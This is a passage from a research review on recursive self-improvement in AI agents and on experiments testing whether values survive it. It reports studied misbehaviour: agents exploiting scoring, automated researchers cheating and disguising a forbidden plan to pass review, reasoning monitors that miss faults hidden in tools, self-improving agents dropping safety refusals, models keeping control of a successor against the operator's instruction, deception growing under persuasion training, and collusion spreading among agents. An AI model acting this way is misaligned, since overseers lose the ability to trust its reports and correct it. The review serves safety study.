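The Darwin Gödel Machine rates an agent by its own score. A successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, chooses parents by the combined success rate of an agent and all its descendants. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* that an agent's own success rate poorly predicts how well its descendants will do. Suppose one agent solves 12 of 20 tasks and its descendants solve 10 of 40, while another solves 8 of 20 and its descendants 30 of 40. The pooled rates are 37% and 63%, so the search favours the second agent, even though it solves fewer tasks itself.

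Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, examined how much long lines of descent add by comparing several search methods on tasks not used in the search. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Polyglot, the starting scaffold scored 57.4% and the Huxley-Gödel method reached 64.0%. A shallow search, which took the best of 96 edits all within two generations of the start, reached 60.6%. Across two models and two benchmarks, the shallow search achieved between two-fifths and two-thirds of the Huxley-Gödel method's gain. The scaffold was only a prompt and a loop that retried once, so a richer one might benefit more from a longer search.

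The Darwin Gödel Machine generates its instructions for self-improvement by a fixed, handmade procedure designed for coding. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, made that procedure editable too. A hyperagent is a single program that contains both the agent that does a task and the agent that modifies it, and it can rewrite both. After 100 iterations on two tasks at once, the median score for predicting which research papers a conference would accept rose from 0 to 0.71, and the score for designing a robot's rewards rose from 0.06 to 0.37. When the original modifier made every change, the scores were 0 and 0.21. The starting score of 0 is misleading, though, because the first agent gave its answers in the wrong format.

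Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also tested directly whether the modifiers had become better at improving agents. They froze modifiers from these runs and gave each 50 attempts to improve an agent at grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, an unfamiliar task. The median gain was 0.62, compared with 0 for the original modifier. Among these systems, this is the best evidence that self-improvement can be recursive, because the modifiers' skill at improving agents carried over to a new task.

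Transferring modifiers gave runs a head start more than it accelerated their improvement. When the modifiers could keep changing for 200 iterations, runs that started with transferred ones reached 0.64 and runs from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues state that they have not established self-accelerating improvement.

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, tested AIDE², a system that rewrites an agent that optimises machine-learning code and other programs. In eight days it tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, raising the agent's grade from 0.703 to 0.778. A version that people had developed over two years scored 0.749. The grades came from data that the agents under test never saw, which made the grades harder to game. On separate tasks, the share of attempts in which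 the agent exploited the scoring fell from 55% to 32%, although nobody had selected for this.

The human-engineered agent proposed the rewrites, using a stronger model than the agents it was rewriting. Srikanth and colleagues also had one of the improved agents propose rewrites. It found further improvements, but the results were too noisy to show whether it was better at this than the human-engineered agent. AIDE² therefore produced better research agents, but did not show that they were better at producing their own successors.

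### Changing the judge

All of these systems keep their evaluation method fixed, but the Red Queen Gödel Machine lets part of it change. Its AI reviewers evolve alongside the agents whose work they grade, which is useful for tasks that have no automatic test, such as writing papers. Within each stage of the search, one frozen reviewer grades every agent. At the end of the stage, a new reviewer can replace it only by scoring higher on a fixed set of examples with known answers or human judgements. After a replacement, the system discards the grades that depended on the old reviewer, because the new one applies a different standard.

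On DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, the system reached 82.1% on unseen tasks, compared with 75.0% for a similar search with a fixed judge. Iacob and colleagues also collected AI-written papers that an earlier reviewer had wrongly accepted, and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. This produced reviewers that were equally strict with human and AI authors. The agents help make their judges, but an outside standard still determines which judge is used.

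Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, removed task scores from the self-improvement loop. In their system, ELITE, an agent examines its own code for weaknesses, proposes several improvements, and builds each one separately from the same parent program. It then reads the resulting programs, identifies which features complement, duplicate or conflict with each other, and combines a compatible selection into a single child. Automatic checks confirm only that the child runs and has the required parts.

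On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, ELITE raised the score from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 88.3%, differences of less than two tasks, but ELITE took about a ninth of the Darwin Gödel Machine's time. Performance collapsed when Ren and colleagues removed the automatic checks, so the agent's own judgement was not enough.

### Mahoney's test applied

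| System | What proposes changes | What judges them | Who chose the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Optimizer | Language model | Score on given tasks | Researchers |
| Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines | The agent itself | Coding benchmark | Researchers |
| AlphaEvolve | Language model | Evaluator program | User |
| Hyperagents | A modifier that can rewrite itself | Benchmarks | Researchers |
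| AIDE² | A separate research agent | Hidden test scores | Researchers |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | A modifier that can rewrite itself | Benchmarks and AI reviewers | Researchers, whose labelled examples select the reviewers |
| ELITE | The agent itself | The agent's reading of the code, and checks that it runs | Researchers wrote the checks and the instructions for reading |

ELITE comes closest to what Mahoney asked for. Its agent decides which features to keep, and the checks that a child runs are similar to the outside events he allowed for. But he also wanted agents that could test whether they had improved. ELITE's agent judges whether features fit together, and it was the researchers who later measured the result and found it was better. ELITE also relies on a model trained on human text and code, which conflicts with his rule against outside help.

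The other systems are evolutionary by his definition, but their changes are not random like those of the genetic algorithms he excluded. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) calls language models that make such changes "intelligent mutation operators". It is better to treat this mixture as a defect in the original distinction than as a third category, because the distinction combined two independent questions: whether changes are random or reasoned, and whether the judge is inside or outside the system. A genetic algorithm has random changes and an outside judge. Mahoney's chess players also changed randomly but used their own test. The Gödel machine makes reasoned changes and judges them itself, while the Darwin Gödel Machine makes reasoned changes and has an outside judge.

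The reasoning behind these changes fails often enough that selection still matters. Only seven of AIDE²'s 99 proposals beat the agent they were meant to improve, and nearly half of the Darwin Gödel Machine's children on SWE-bench could not reliably edit code. Reasoning does not make an outside test harder to exploit either. The agent that deleted the markers found a flaw after only two modifications, and blind changes to the code would probably have taken far longer.

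The search favors agents that score well on a test people wrote, so the agents are not competing for resources. Seizing computing power would help an agent only if it raised the agent's score. This is closer to the domestication Boudry and Friederich describe than to the struggle Mahoney's argument leads to.

### How far a frozen model can go

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, ask when repeated revision must level off. Suppose an agent's work starts at quality V₀, nothing it can reach has a quality above B, and each round of revision t adds a gain ηₜ. Then:

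η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ B − V₀

If the starting value V₀ is 0.6 and the ceiling B is 0.9, at most 30 rounds can each add 0.01, and in the long run the gains must shrink towards zero. The gains can stay above a fixed positive amount forever only if there is no fixed ceiling, which requires the set of changes the agent can reach to keep growing. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues call this the stationarity dichotomy.

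A frozen model may set a final ceiling on how far an agent can improve, while rewriting the scaffold can bring more changes within reach below that ceiling. An agent might, for instance, write a script for running tests in isolation and then use it to check repairs that it could not check before. If both are true, an agent with frozen weights must eventually level off, but its progress need not slow steadily before then. Raising the ceiling requires changing the model. Regulators or companies that reassess an AI only after retraining could therefore miss a large gain from a new scaffold.

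The mathematics is elementary, as Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge, and the conclusion depends mostly on the assumptions. The Darwin Gödel Machine's result with Claude 3.7 Sonnet supports one of them, since a new scaffold tripled what a frozen model could do. No experiment has found a final ceiling. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose holding a model fixed and adding abilities to its scaffold one at a time, but have not done so. They found that an agent revising its own work on 55 programming tasks gained less with each round, though the remaining tasks were also harder. In 401 real development sessions, the amount of code changed fell from one saved version to the next. The same happened in 9,395 sessions from before AI tools, so the decline may have nothing to do with a limit on AI.

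Most research stays well within such limits. In a July 2026 survey of 1,250 papers, Chen and colleagues found that nearly all involve what they call "bounded self-refinement", which relies on a fixed outside evaluator. In "open-ended" RSI, by contrast, a process also changes its own criteria and has no fixed anchor. By their definition, even the Red Queen Gödel Machine is anchored, because its labelled examples never change. Of the papers surveyed, 393 concern systems that improve while in use, 340 training on self-generated data or rewards, 318 evaluators, 139 automated research, and 60 theory, limits and safety.

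These counts are approximate. One person checked the classification, the papers are a sample found by keyword searches, and about 54 of them are only loosely related to the subject. The survey covers only published research, so it could miss more advanced work inside AI companies.

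## Experiments on whether self-improvement keeps an AI's values

The task scores that guide the Darwin Gödel Machine and similar systems usually don't measure safety, so researchers have to test separately what happens to an agent's values. Because nobody can yet read a language model's values directly, they test its behaviour, such as whether it refuses to write malicious software or keeps a user's medical records private.

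### Safety before and after

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested how safe existing self-improving systems were before and after improving. They covered changes an agent can make to its underlying model, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps it follows).

The systems that changed their models trained on tasks they had generated for themselves. One, Absolute-Zero, alternates between inventing coding problems and solving them. The safety benchmarks included HarmBench, SALAD-Bench and HEx-PHI, which contain harmful requests, and RedCode-Gen, which contains requests for risky code. All the models that trained on their own data became less safe, even when that data contained nothing openly harmful. Shao and colleagues also tested Absolute-Zero on HarmBench every 10 steps during 200 steps of training, and its safety declined gradually. SEAgent, a system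 that operates a computer, at first refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites. After training itself, it carried out such instructions and no longer avoided the sites.

Some of the Absolute-Zero models were base versions, which lack the usual training in refusing requests, so they had less safety to lose. The memory and workflow results are easier to interpret. The last column of the table shows the results when Shao and colleagues added a short warning to the agent's instructions, such as telling it to treat its memories as references and decide for itself.

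| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (coding agent, 3 rounds) | Refuses to write harmful code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| | Harmful request succeeds | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Memory (advice and service agents) | Acts against the user's or employer's interests | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow (20 rounds) | Refuses to write harmful code | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
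| | Harmful request succeeds | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The coding agent's memory consisted of strategies it had drawn from ordinary programming tasks. Its refusal rate fell by 45 percentage points, but the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose by only 20, so it often stopped refusing without producing the harmful program. Because the model's weights did not change, deleting the memory would restore the original agent, which is not true of an agent that has retrained itself.

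The new workflow looked harmless. It made three attempts at each task and combined them, tending to prefer the most detailed answer. If the attempts refused independently and the workflow used any answer that wasn't a refusal, it would refuse only when all three did. The probability of that is 0.363³, or about 5%, which is close to the 5.6% in the table. Real attempts at the same task tend to agree, so this can't be the whole explanation, but it shows how an agent can become less safe without any change in the model.

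For most of the tests on advice and service agents, Shao and colleagues wrote the past experiences themselves, in 40 cases from sales, service, medicine and finance. The 71.8% therefore measures how strongly a misleading memory can influence an agent, but not how often an agent would form one. In a separate simulation of 100 customer-service rounds, the agent's behaviour was stable until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to associate refunds with high ratings, and its safety collapsed by round 60.

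The tool experiments have no comparable score from before the change. Across eight models, agents that made a tool and reused it behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. When Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in popular software projects, the best of six models refused to adopt it only 7.3% of the time. Explicitly telling that model to check for danger raised its refusal rate to 69%. This looks more like carelessness than a change of values, because no earlier version of the agent was shown to do better.

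Nothing in these systems' self-improvement process selected for safety. The safety losses are therefore what one would expect from the theorem that a proxy score can rise while the true score falls, and they do not show that a gate that also tested safety would fail. A safety repair after self-training raised one Absolute-Zero model's safety score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its score before self-training.

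### Separating self-improvement from chance

Language models act partly at random, so an agent that fails a safety test after modifying itself may have failed by chance. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) pairs each self-improving agent with a twin that cannot modify itself, to try to separate the effects of self-modification from chance.

The agents are personal assistants with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. Each of 48 sequences begins with five tasks, during which the assistant may rewrite its standing instructions, its memory procedures or its tools. It learns whether it completed each task but never how safely it behaved. The researchers then turn off self-modification and give the assistant five more tasks, all of which it can complete safely. They attribute a failure to self-improvement only if the twin handles the same task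 safely and an AI judge traces the failure to something the assistant wrote earlier.

With three different models, this gave 720 safety tests. The self-improving assistants completed 47.2% of the tasks and their twins 35.7%. But the self-improving assistants failed 316 of the safety tests (43.9%), while the twins failed none. Many failures happened because an assistant applied a useful shortcut where it did not belong. For example, one assistant built a tool that removed sensitive details only on request. Changes to tools led to failures in 55.8% of tests, compared with 38.8% for changes to instructions and 37.1% for changes to memory.

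The twins' perfect record is largely a result of the method. Das and colleagues started from tasks that the twins had completed safely, then had a program rewrite each one up to five times, looking for a version on which only the self-improving assistant failed. The counts for every version they tried give a fairer comparison:

| Outcome | Attempts out of 3,435 |
|---|---|
| Both failed | 591 |
| Only the self-improving assistant failed | 514 |
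| Only the twin failed | 242 |
| Neither failed | 2,088 |

The self-improving assistants failed 32% of the time and the twins 24%. If self-improvement made no difference, the middle two rows should be about equal, and chance alone is very unlikely to produce a gap this large. Self-improvement seems to have caused harm in these experiments, but it raised the number of failures by about a third, a much smaller effect than one would infer from 316 against none. The usual effect may be even smaller, since the program was searching for tasks on which the two would differ. The comparison also tests self-modification as a whole. As Das and colleagues acknowledge, blaming a particular tool or instruction would require a twin that differs only in that item.

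They also built a monitor that reads an assistant's reasoning before it acts. On one model, the monitor stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the failures due to instructions or memory but only 55% of those due to tools, because an assistant can reason harmlessly and then run a tool with a fault in its code.

### Putting a limit on drift

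A developer could also try to measure drift during improvement and stop when it becomes too large. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, do this with a Goal Drift Index, which compares a model's latest answer with its first:

drift = 0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × distribution + 0.21 × structure + 0.12 × vocabulary

Each term is a distance between 0 (no change) and 1. The meaning term is the distance between numerical representations of the two answers, and the distribution term is how far recent answers as a group have moved from the original ones. The structure term covers features such as length and lists. If the four distances are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4, in the order of the formula, the index is 0.345. Sahoo and colleagues fitted the weights to examples that people had labelled as drifting or not, and set the limit at 0.44.

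They also impose constraints, for instance that code must be valid Python and that answers must not invent facts. The process stops if drift passes its limit, if an answer satisfies none of the constraints, or if the estimated risk of losing earlier gains becomes too high. It also stops when quality changes by less than 0.01 for three cycles in a row, or after 20 cycles at most. The tests used a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on 63 tasks of each kind:

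| Tasks | Quality at start | Quality at end | Average drift | Constraints satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 100% |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 100% |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 98.7% |

The truthfulness tasks improved least and produced 170 violations, more than half of them invented facts. Quality rose with little drift in the earliest cycles, but by the second or third cycle each gain came with more drift.

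Sahoo and colleagues did not run the same tasks without safeguards, so these figures do not show how much the safeguards reduced drift or improvement. They expect an unguarded system to drift much further, but did not test one. They also give two incompatible figures for the share of tasks that settled on a stable answer, 27.5% and 91.5%, so their account of how the process behaves over many cycles is unreliable.

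A larger problem is that the index measures difference, whether or not the difference is bad. Correcting a wrong answer changes its meaning and wording, so it counts as drift. If the first answer reflects bad values, an index of zero means that the model has kept them. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Their "improved model" is also the same model with a new prompt asking it to revise its answer, so the experiment is closer to editing a draft than to building a successor.

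### AIs that make other AIs safer

If AI can improve skills, it may also be able to improve safety when asked. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They used ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, power seeking, flattery of users and giving in to "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

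For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the research literature, proposed ways to train a small open model, and shared their results. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU, and it could not copy the behaviour of a stronger AI. On each of three to five benchmarks, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

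share = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.8 therefore counts as 0.5. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which drops sharply if any one share is low. Shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The agents made progress on all ten failures. In every case the best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. In conversations where another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better on almost every failure. These checks make it unlikely that the agents had only learned to pass particular tests.

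For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. Five agents cost about $130 over that time at the quoted rate of $4 an hour each, not counting the GPUs. Eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

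The contest favored the agents, however, because the human researchers could not see their results and try again. The agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, compared with about four human ideas per failure. Even if every method were equally good and the scores differed only by random noise, the best of 150 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of four only about 1. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They conclude that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine.

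In another experiment, closer to recursive self-improvement, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had received some but not most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the new version scored 65% on a behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the released model. An AI can therefore make a somewhat stronger one behave better, at least on the failures it has been told to fix. Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the same audit, so the 65% probably overstates the new version's behaviour slightly. Chen and colleagues did not test whether such gains last through extensive further training on other tasks.

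A monitor confirmed that the agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. A few agents imitated the benchmarks in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan so that it would pass review. None of these became a reported method, but the monitor may have missed other cases.

### Mistakes that pass review

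Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that a plan for automating safety research could fail even if no AI tries to sabotage it. In the plan, people and an AI, Agent N, together make Agent N+1 safe, then estimate the chance that it is secretly pursuing goals of its own. If the estimate is low enough, Agent N+1 goes to work on Agent N+2, and so on.

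Their main reason is that the final estimate depends on judgements that people make badly and cannot easily check, such as how far a test of honesty predicts what a more powerful AI will do outside the test. An agent that learns from people's approval will tend to make the mistakes that people do not notice. It may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which lets the AI being tested know that it is in a test.

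Evidence can mislead even when every individual result is correct. Suppose there is an even chance that the successor is scheming, and each of ten studies would miss a scheming AI half the time. If all ten find nothing and their errors are independent, the chance that the AI is scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption and would miss any scheming AI, the chance of scheming is still about 9%, and more studies of the same kind would barely reduce it. Agents that share weights and training data are especially likely to share assumptions.

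In most sciences, later work exposes such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues think this correction might come too late in alignment, because acting on a mistaken estimate could mean releasing a dangerous AI. They don't measure how often this would happen, and they accept that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to spot. Some errors would presumably show up in less capable successors before any became dangerous. But the argument holds if even a few important errors go undetected, and there are many chances for that in a long chain of successors.

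The success of the automated researchers does not refute this argument. Chen and colleagues chose failures that already had good benchmarks, partly because work on them is safer to automate, and they name unknown failures without benchmarks as a problem for future work. The two groups agree that AI can reduce failures that people know how to measure. It is unclear how much confidence this should give about failures that people have not thought to measure.

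### Which values the successor gets

An AI that builds its successor might also pass on something its operators did not want. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) reports experiments on models trained to identify with, for instance, their goals, their preferences or their model family. Base models almost always left control of a successor to the operator and made it a continuation of themselves only 4% of the time. Models with one of those three self-conceptions made the successor a continuation of themselves 43% to 48% of the time, against the operator's instruction. This is a form of goal preservation in which the AI keeps its view of itself at the expense of what people asked for.

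Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, gave coding agents values from a standard psychological theory and held them fixed through several rounds of self-improvement. Agents with openness-to-change values did better on new data, while those with conservation values did worse than agents given none. These differences shrank when the agents could revise their values. This is weak evidence that assigned values may not last once an agent can edit them, because similar scores do not prove that the values became similar. The values tested also concern how to approach a task, which differs from caring about people.

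### How long the chains are

Harm can pass from one version to the next. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on hyperagents, programs that can rewrite their own method of improvement. Some of the training tasks used websites whose identity could not be verified, so the improver added a standing instruction to skip the identity check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further improvement on tasks without such websites.

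Safety can also improve over several rounds if the gate tests for it. Pu and colleagues describe ReSI, a system that keeps the candidate with the largest safety gain among those that remain helpful and follow instructions. But its four models went through only one to three accepted rounds. Another study in their survey gave a web agent memories of refusing requests. The agent took fewer unsafe actions but also refused more harmless requests, so more refusals don't necessarily mean better values.

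No study has shown stable values over a long chain of AIs in which each one builds the next. Absolute-Zero's 200 steps trained a single model, and its safety declined. The 100 customer-service rounds changed only an agent's memory, and SAHOO's cycles revised answers. Pu and colleagues call it an open question whether alignment lasts when systems repeatedly revise and reuse their own methods of improvement.

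Testing a short chain of successors gives very little assurance about a long one. Suppose each new version has the same chance of losing its values, and a single chain passes every test. At the usual 95% confidence level, three good versions rule out only a risk above 63% per version, and 20 rule out a risk above 14%. Ruling out a risk above 1% would take 299. At a 1% risk per version, a chain of 69 successors would still have only about a 50% chance of keeping its values. The calculation also assumes that the tests detect every loss and that the risk does not rise as the AIs become more capable.

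## Experiments in which AI agents compete or share resources

A single line of successors can lose its values even without rivals, but the selection argument concerns many AIs at once. Researchers have tested parts of this argument by giving groups of programs or AI agents a limited resource to share or an audience to win over. Because the researchers built each setting and decided what it rewarded, the results can show what selection does to AIs once it is present, but not that self-improving AIs would create that selection.

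### Programs that fight over a computer

The ecologist Thomas S. Ray built Tierra, a classic experiment of this kind, in the early 1990s. Its programs copied themselves inside a shared computer memory, with occasional random errors. Memory and processor time were limited, so programs that copied themselves more efficiently spread at the expense of others. Some programs evolved into parasites, which lacked copying instructions and used a neighbour's.

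Ray gave the programs no task and no score, so Tierra comes closer than the other experiments to the struggle Mahoney's argument leads to. It shows that programs can evolve to live off others even if nobody rewards it and no program plans it. But Ray imposed the scarcity, and his programs did little except copy themselves. In Avida, a later system, programs could also earn rewards for logic tasks, and they evolved to perform complex ones.

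In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model instead of random errors to change programs. They used Core War, a game from 1984 in which programs called warriors share a memory of about 8,000 cells. A warrior can overwrite an opponent's next instruction with one that stops it, and the last warrior running wins. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini wrote warriors and proposed changes to them. In each round, they searched for a warrior that could beat the winners of all previous rounds.

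The researchers also chose the scoring rule. At every step of a battle, the warriors still running share a fixed amount of credit. If one of two warriors stops the other halfway through, it gets half the credit for the first half and all of it for the second, or 75% of the total.

After one round against each of 294 human-written warriors, the evolved warriors could together beat or draw with 96% of them. A single evolved warrior beat or drew with only 28% on average, so most were specialists. Over more rounds, the evolved warriors did better against human-written warriors they had not faced before, and one beat 80% of them. Across 96 separate runs, the evolved warriors' behavior also became more similar, but their code did not.

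This gives some support to the idea that competition can push different designs towards the same behaviour. The effect was weak, and Kumar and colleagues could detect it only by combining many runs. When each new warrior had to beat only the latest winner, the results often went in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors, instead of improving steadily. Testing each new warrior against as many as ten earlier winners reduced these cycles by 77%. The warriors were hostile because the score rewarded them for stopping others. The experiment was not recursive self-improvement, because the language model that wrote the warriors never changed.

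### Competing for an audience

AI companies mostly compete for customers, which is a milder contest. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) simulated it. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote advertisements, election campaign statements and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who chose between pairs of messages. El and Zou then trained each model on its winning messages. In a second version, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of both messages in a pair.

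The table shows the results of the second version. A win rate of 50% would mean that training made no difference to the audience's choices. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the advertisements for misrepresentation and the other messages for disinformation.

| Task | Model | Win rate against untrained model | Deceptive before | Deceptive after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
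| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, although the models had instructions to be truthful. Some of the falsehoods were small. One advertisement called a watch case silicone, which the product description did not mention, and one post changed "at least 78" deaths in a bombing to 80.

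The percentages in the paper's abstract make the effect look larger. The 188.6% rise in disinformation is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of the training. The 6.3% is a win rate 6.3 points above 50%, and the version that achieved it increased deception by only 5.7%.

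The gain in persuasiveness seems real. In El and Zou's test with human readers, people preferred the trained Llama model's advertisements to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost the same share as with the simulated audience. It is less clear that deception caused this preference. In the first version of the training, Qwen's win rate in sales hardly changed, yet its rate of misrepresentation rose from 0.9% to 1.4%. Some of the increase may therefore come from the training itself. A comparison with a model trained on randomly chosen messages could test this.

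The audience chose the winners and the researchers trained the models on them, so this too was closer to domestication than to a struggle between AIs. The simulated customers saw only the messages, so they could not catch a false claim, return a product or sue. The experiment supports the worry that a market will reward deception if nobody checks. It does not test whether the courts, regulators and customers that made flying safer would prevent such deception.

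### Learning from rewards and from each other

In *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), the agents' weights stay fixed after initial training. The agents adapt by reading a record of earlier choices and rewards before each new decision.

The first experiment gave individual agents mathematics problems. Using a coding tool cost 0.7 units, and reasoning without it cost 0.2. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5.0 on a hard one. The agents first worked through some easy problems, for which they seldom needed the tool, and then attempted hard ones. For one model that the researchers had trained to use the tool, five rounds of this reduced tool use on hard problems from 57% to 17% and accuracy from 59% to 45%. Without that training, the same model's accuracy fell less, from 55% to 50%.

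The payoffs give little evidence that the agent had become more selfish, although Han and colleagues call this drift "self-interested". On a hard problem, the tool is worth its extra cost of 0.5 if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. After training, the model's average earnings on hard problems, net of costs, fell from about 2.5 to 2.0. It had failed to adapt sensibly, carrying over to hard problems a habit that raises earnings only on easy ones.

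In the second experiment, eight agents each decided whether to collude, and all of them could see what the others had done in earlier rounds. Each colluder's capital grew by 20% if enough agents colluded and shrank by 20% if too few did. Agents that did not collude kept what they had. Colluding therefore raises an agent's expected capital if the chance of success is above one half, so each agent's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do.

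When success required four colluders, 77% of the untrained agents colluded at first. Among agents that the researchers had trained not to collude, 57% did so under one training method and 36% under another. Over three rounds, collusion spread when success required two or four colluders and declined, often almost to zero, when it required six or eight. In one run that required four colluders, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third.

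Imitation can therefore spread a forbidden strategy through a group or eliminate it, depending on whether early attempts succeed. The researchers set how easily those attempts could succeed. Colluding also took nothing from anyone in this game, so the result may be weak evidence about strategies with obvious victims. The effects of training lasted better in a third experiment, in which two groups with opposite aims bargained over a number. Agents trained to keep to their side's aim rarely departed from it over six rounds, while untrained agents did so increasingly often.

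Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested selection more directly in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They had three language models write strategies for simple games as computer code, telling the models to adopt either a collective attitude, serving the group, or a selfish one. They then simulated 512 users, each with an AI assistant that played one of these strategies. After each set of games, every user compared results with another user chosen at random, and was more likely to copy that user's model and attitude if the other user had earned more. The table shows the outcome after 2,000 generations, with welfare scaled so that 0% is the worst possible total and 100% the best.

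| Game | Players per group | Share serving the group | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying for a public good | 4 | 40% | 65% |
| | 64 | 11% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 4 | 18% | 57% |
| | 64 | 9% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 4 | 56% | 91% |
| | 64 | 19% | 15% |

The first game shows why group size matters. A player who contributes gives up 1 unit and adds 2 units to a pot that everyone shares equally. The contributor gets back 0.5 units in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Selfish players always do better than contributors in the same group. But groups of four sometimes contain only contributors by chance, and these players earn so much that other users copy them. This almost never happens in groups of 64.

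This illustrates the selection argument. Selfish strategies spread because they earned more, and everyone ended up poorer. But Willis and colleagues created the selfish variants and imposed the rule of copying higher earners. Their model also leaves out brand loyalty, switching costs and any other reason to choose an AI besides its payoff. The agents could not communicate or recognise one another, which removed two common ways of sustaining cooperation.

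### Sharing a resource

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a language model share a resource for 12 months. In one version, the resource is fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of them. Each month the agents choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit, so five agents can each take 10 tons from a full lake without depleting it. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers.

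The instructions did not tell the agents to be either greedy or cooperative. Most of the 15 models tested never made the resource last the full 12 months. GPT-4o did best, succeeding in 8 of 15 runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 7. These models are old, so the reasons they failed matter more now than their success rates. Models that were better at calculating how much they could safely take made the resource last longer. Telling each agent how much everyone could take without depleting the resource made it last four months longer on average. Many of the collapses therefore seem to have come from poor foresight, not necessarily greed.

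However, *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites experiments on public goods and coordination in which stronger reasoning did not reliably lead to cooperation. Communication helped in GovSim. Among the four most successful models, agents overused the resource by 22% more when they could not talk. When they could, they usually agreed on a safe limit. But agents that can coordinate are not necessarily friendly to people, because they could also collude.

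Piatti and colleagues also took a group of four GPT-4o agents and added a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit. Successful runs fell from 8 to 5 out of 15. In one of the successful runs, the others persuaded the newcomer to take less. All the agents had the same rights to the resource, which *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) identifies as a limit of GovSim. The simulation therefore does not test whether cooperation survives when one agent has much more power than the rest.

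In the latest follow-up, *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents wrote binding laws as short programs. A law could limit catches, impose fines, redistribute savings or remove a member. Software tested each proposal, and a majority vote put it into force. Each agent needed 7 units of fish per round, so the group needed 35. When fish were abundant, the lake could supply 50 units per round indefinitely. In a severe shortage, it could sustain a catch of only 28, enough for four agents.

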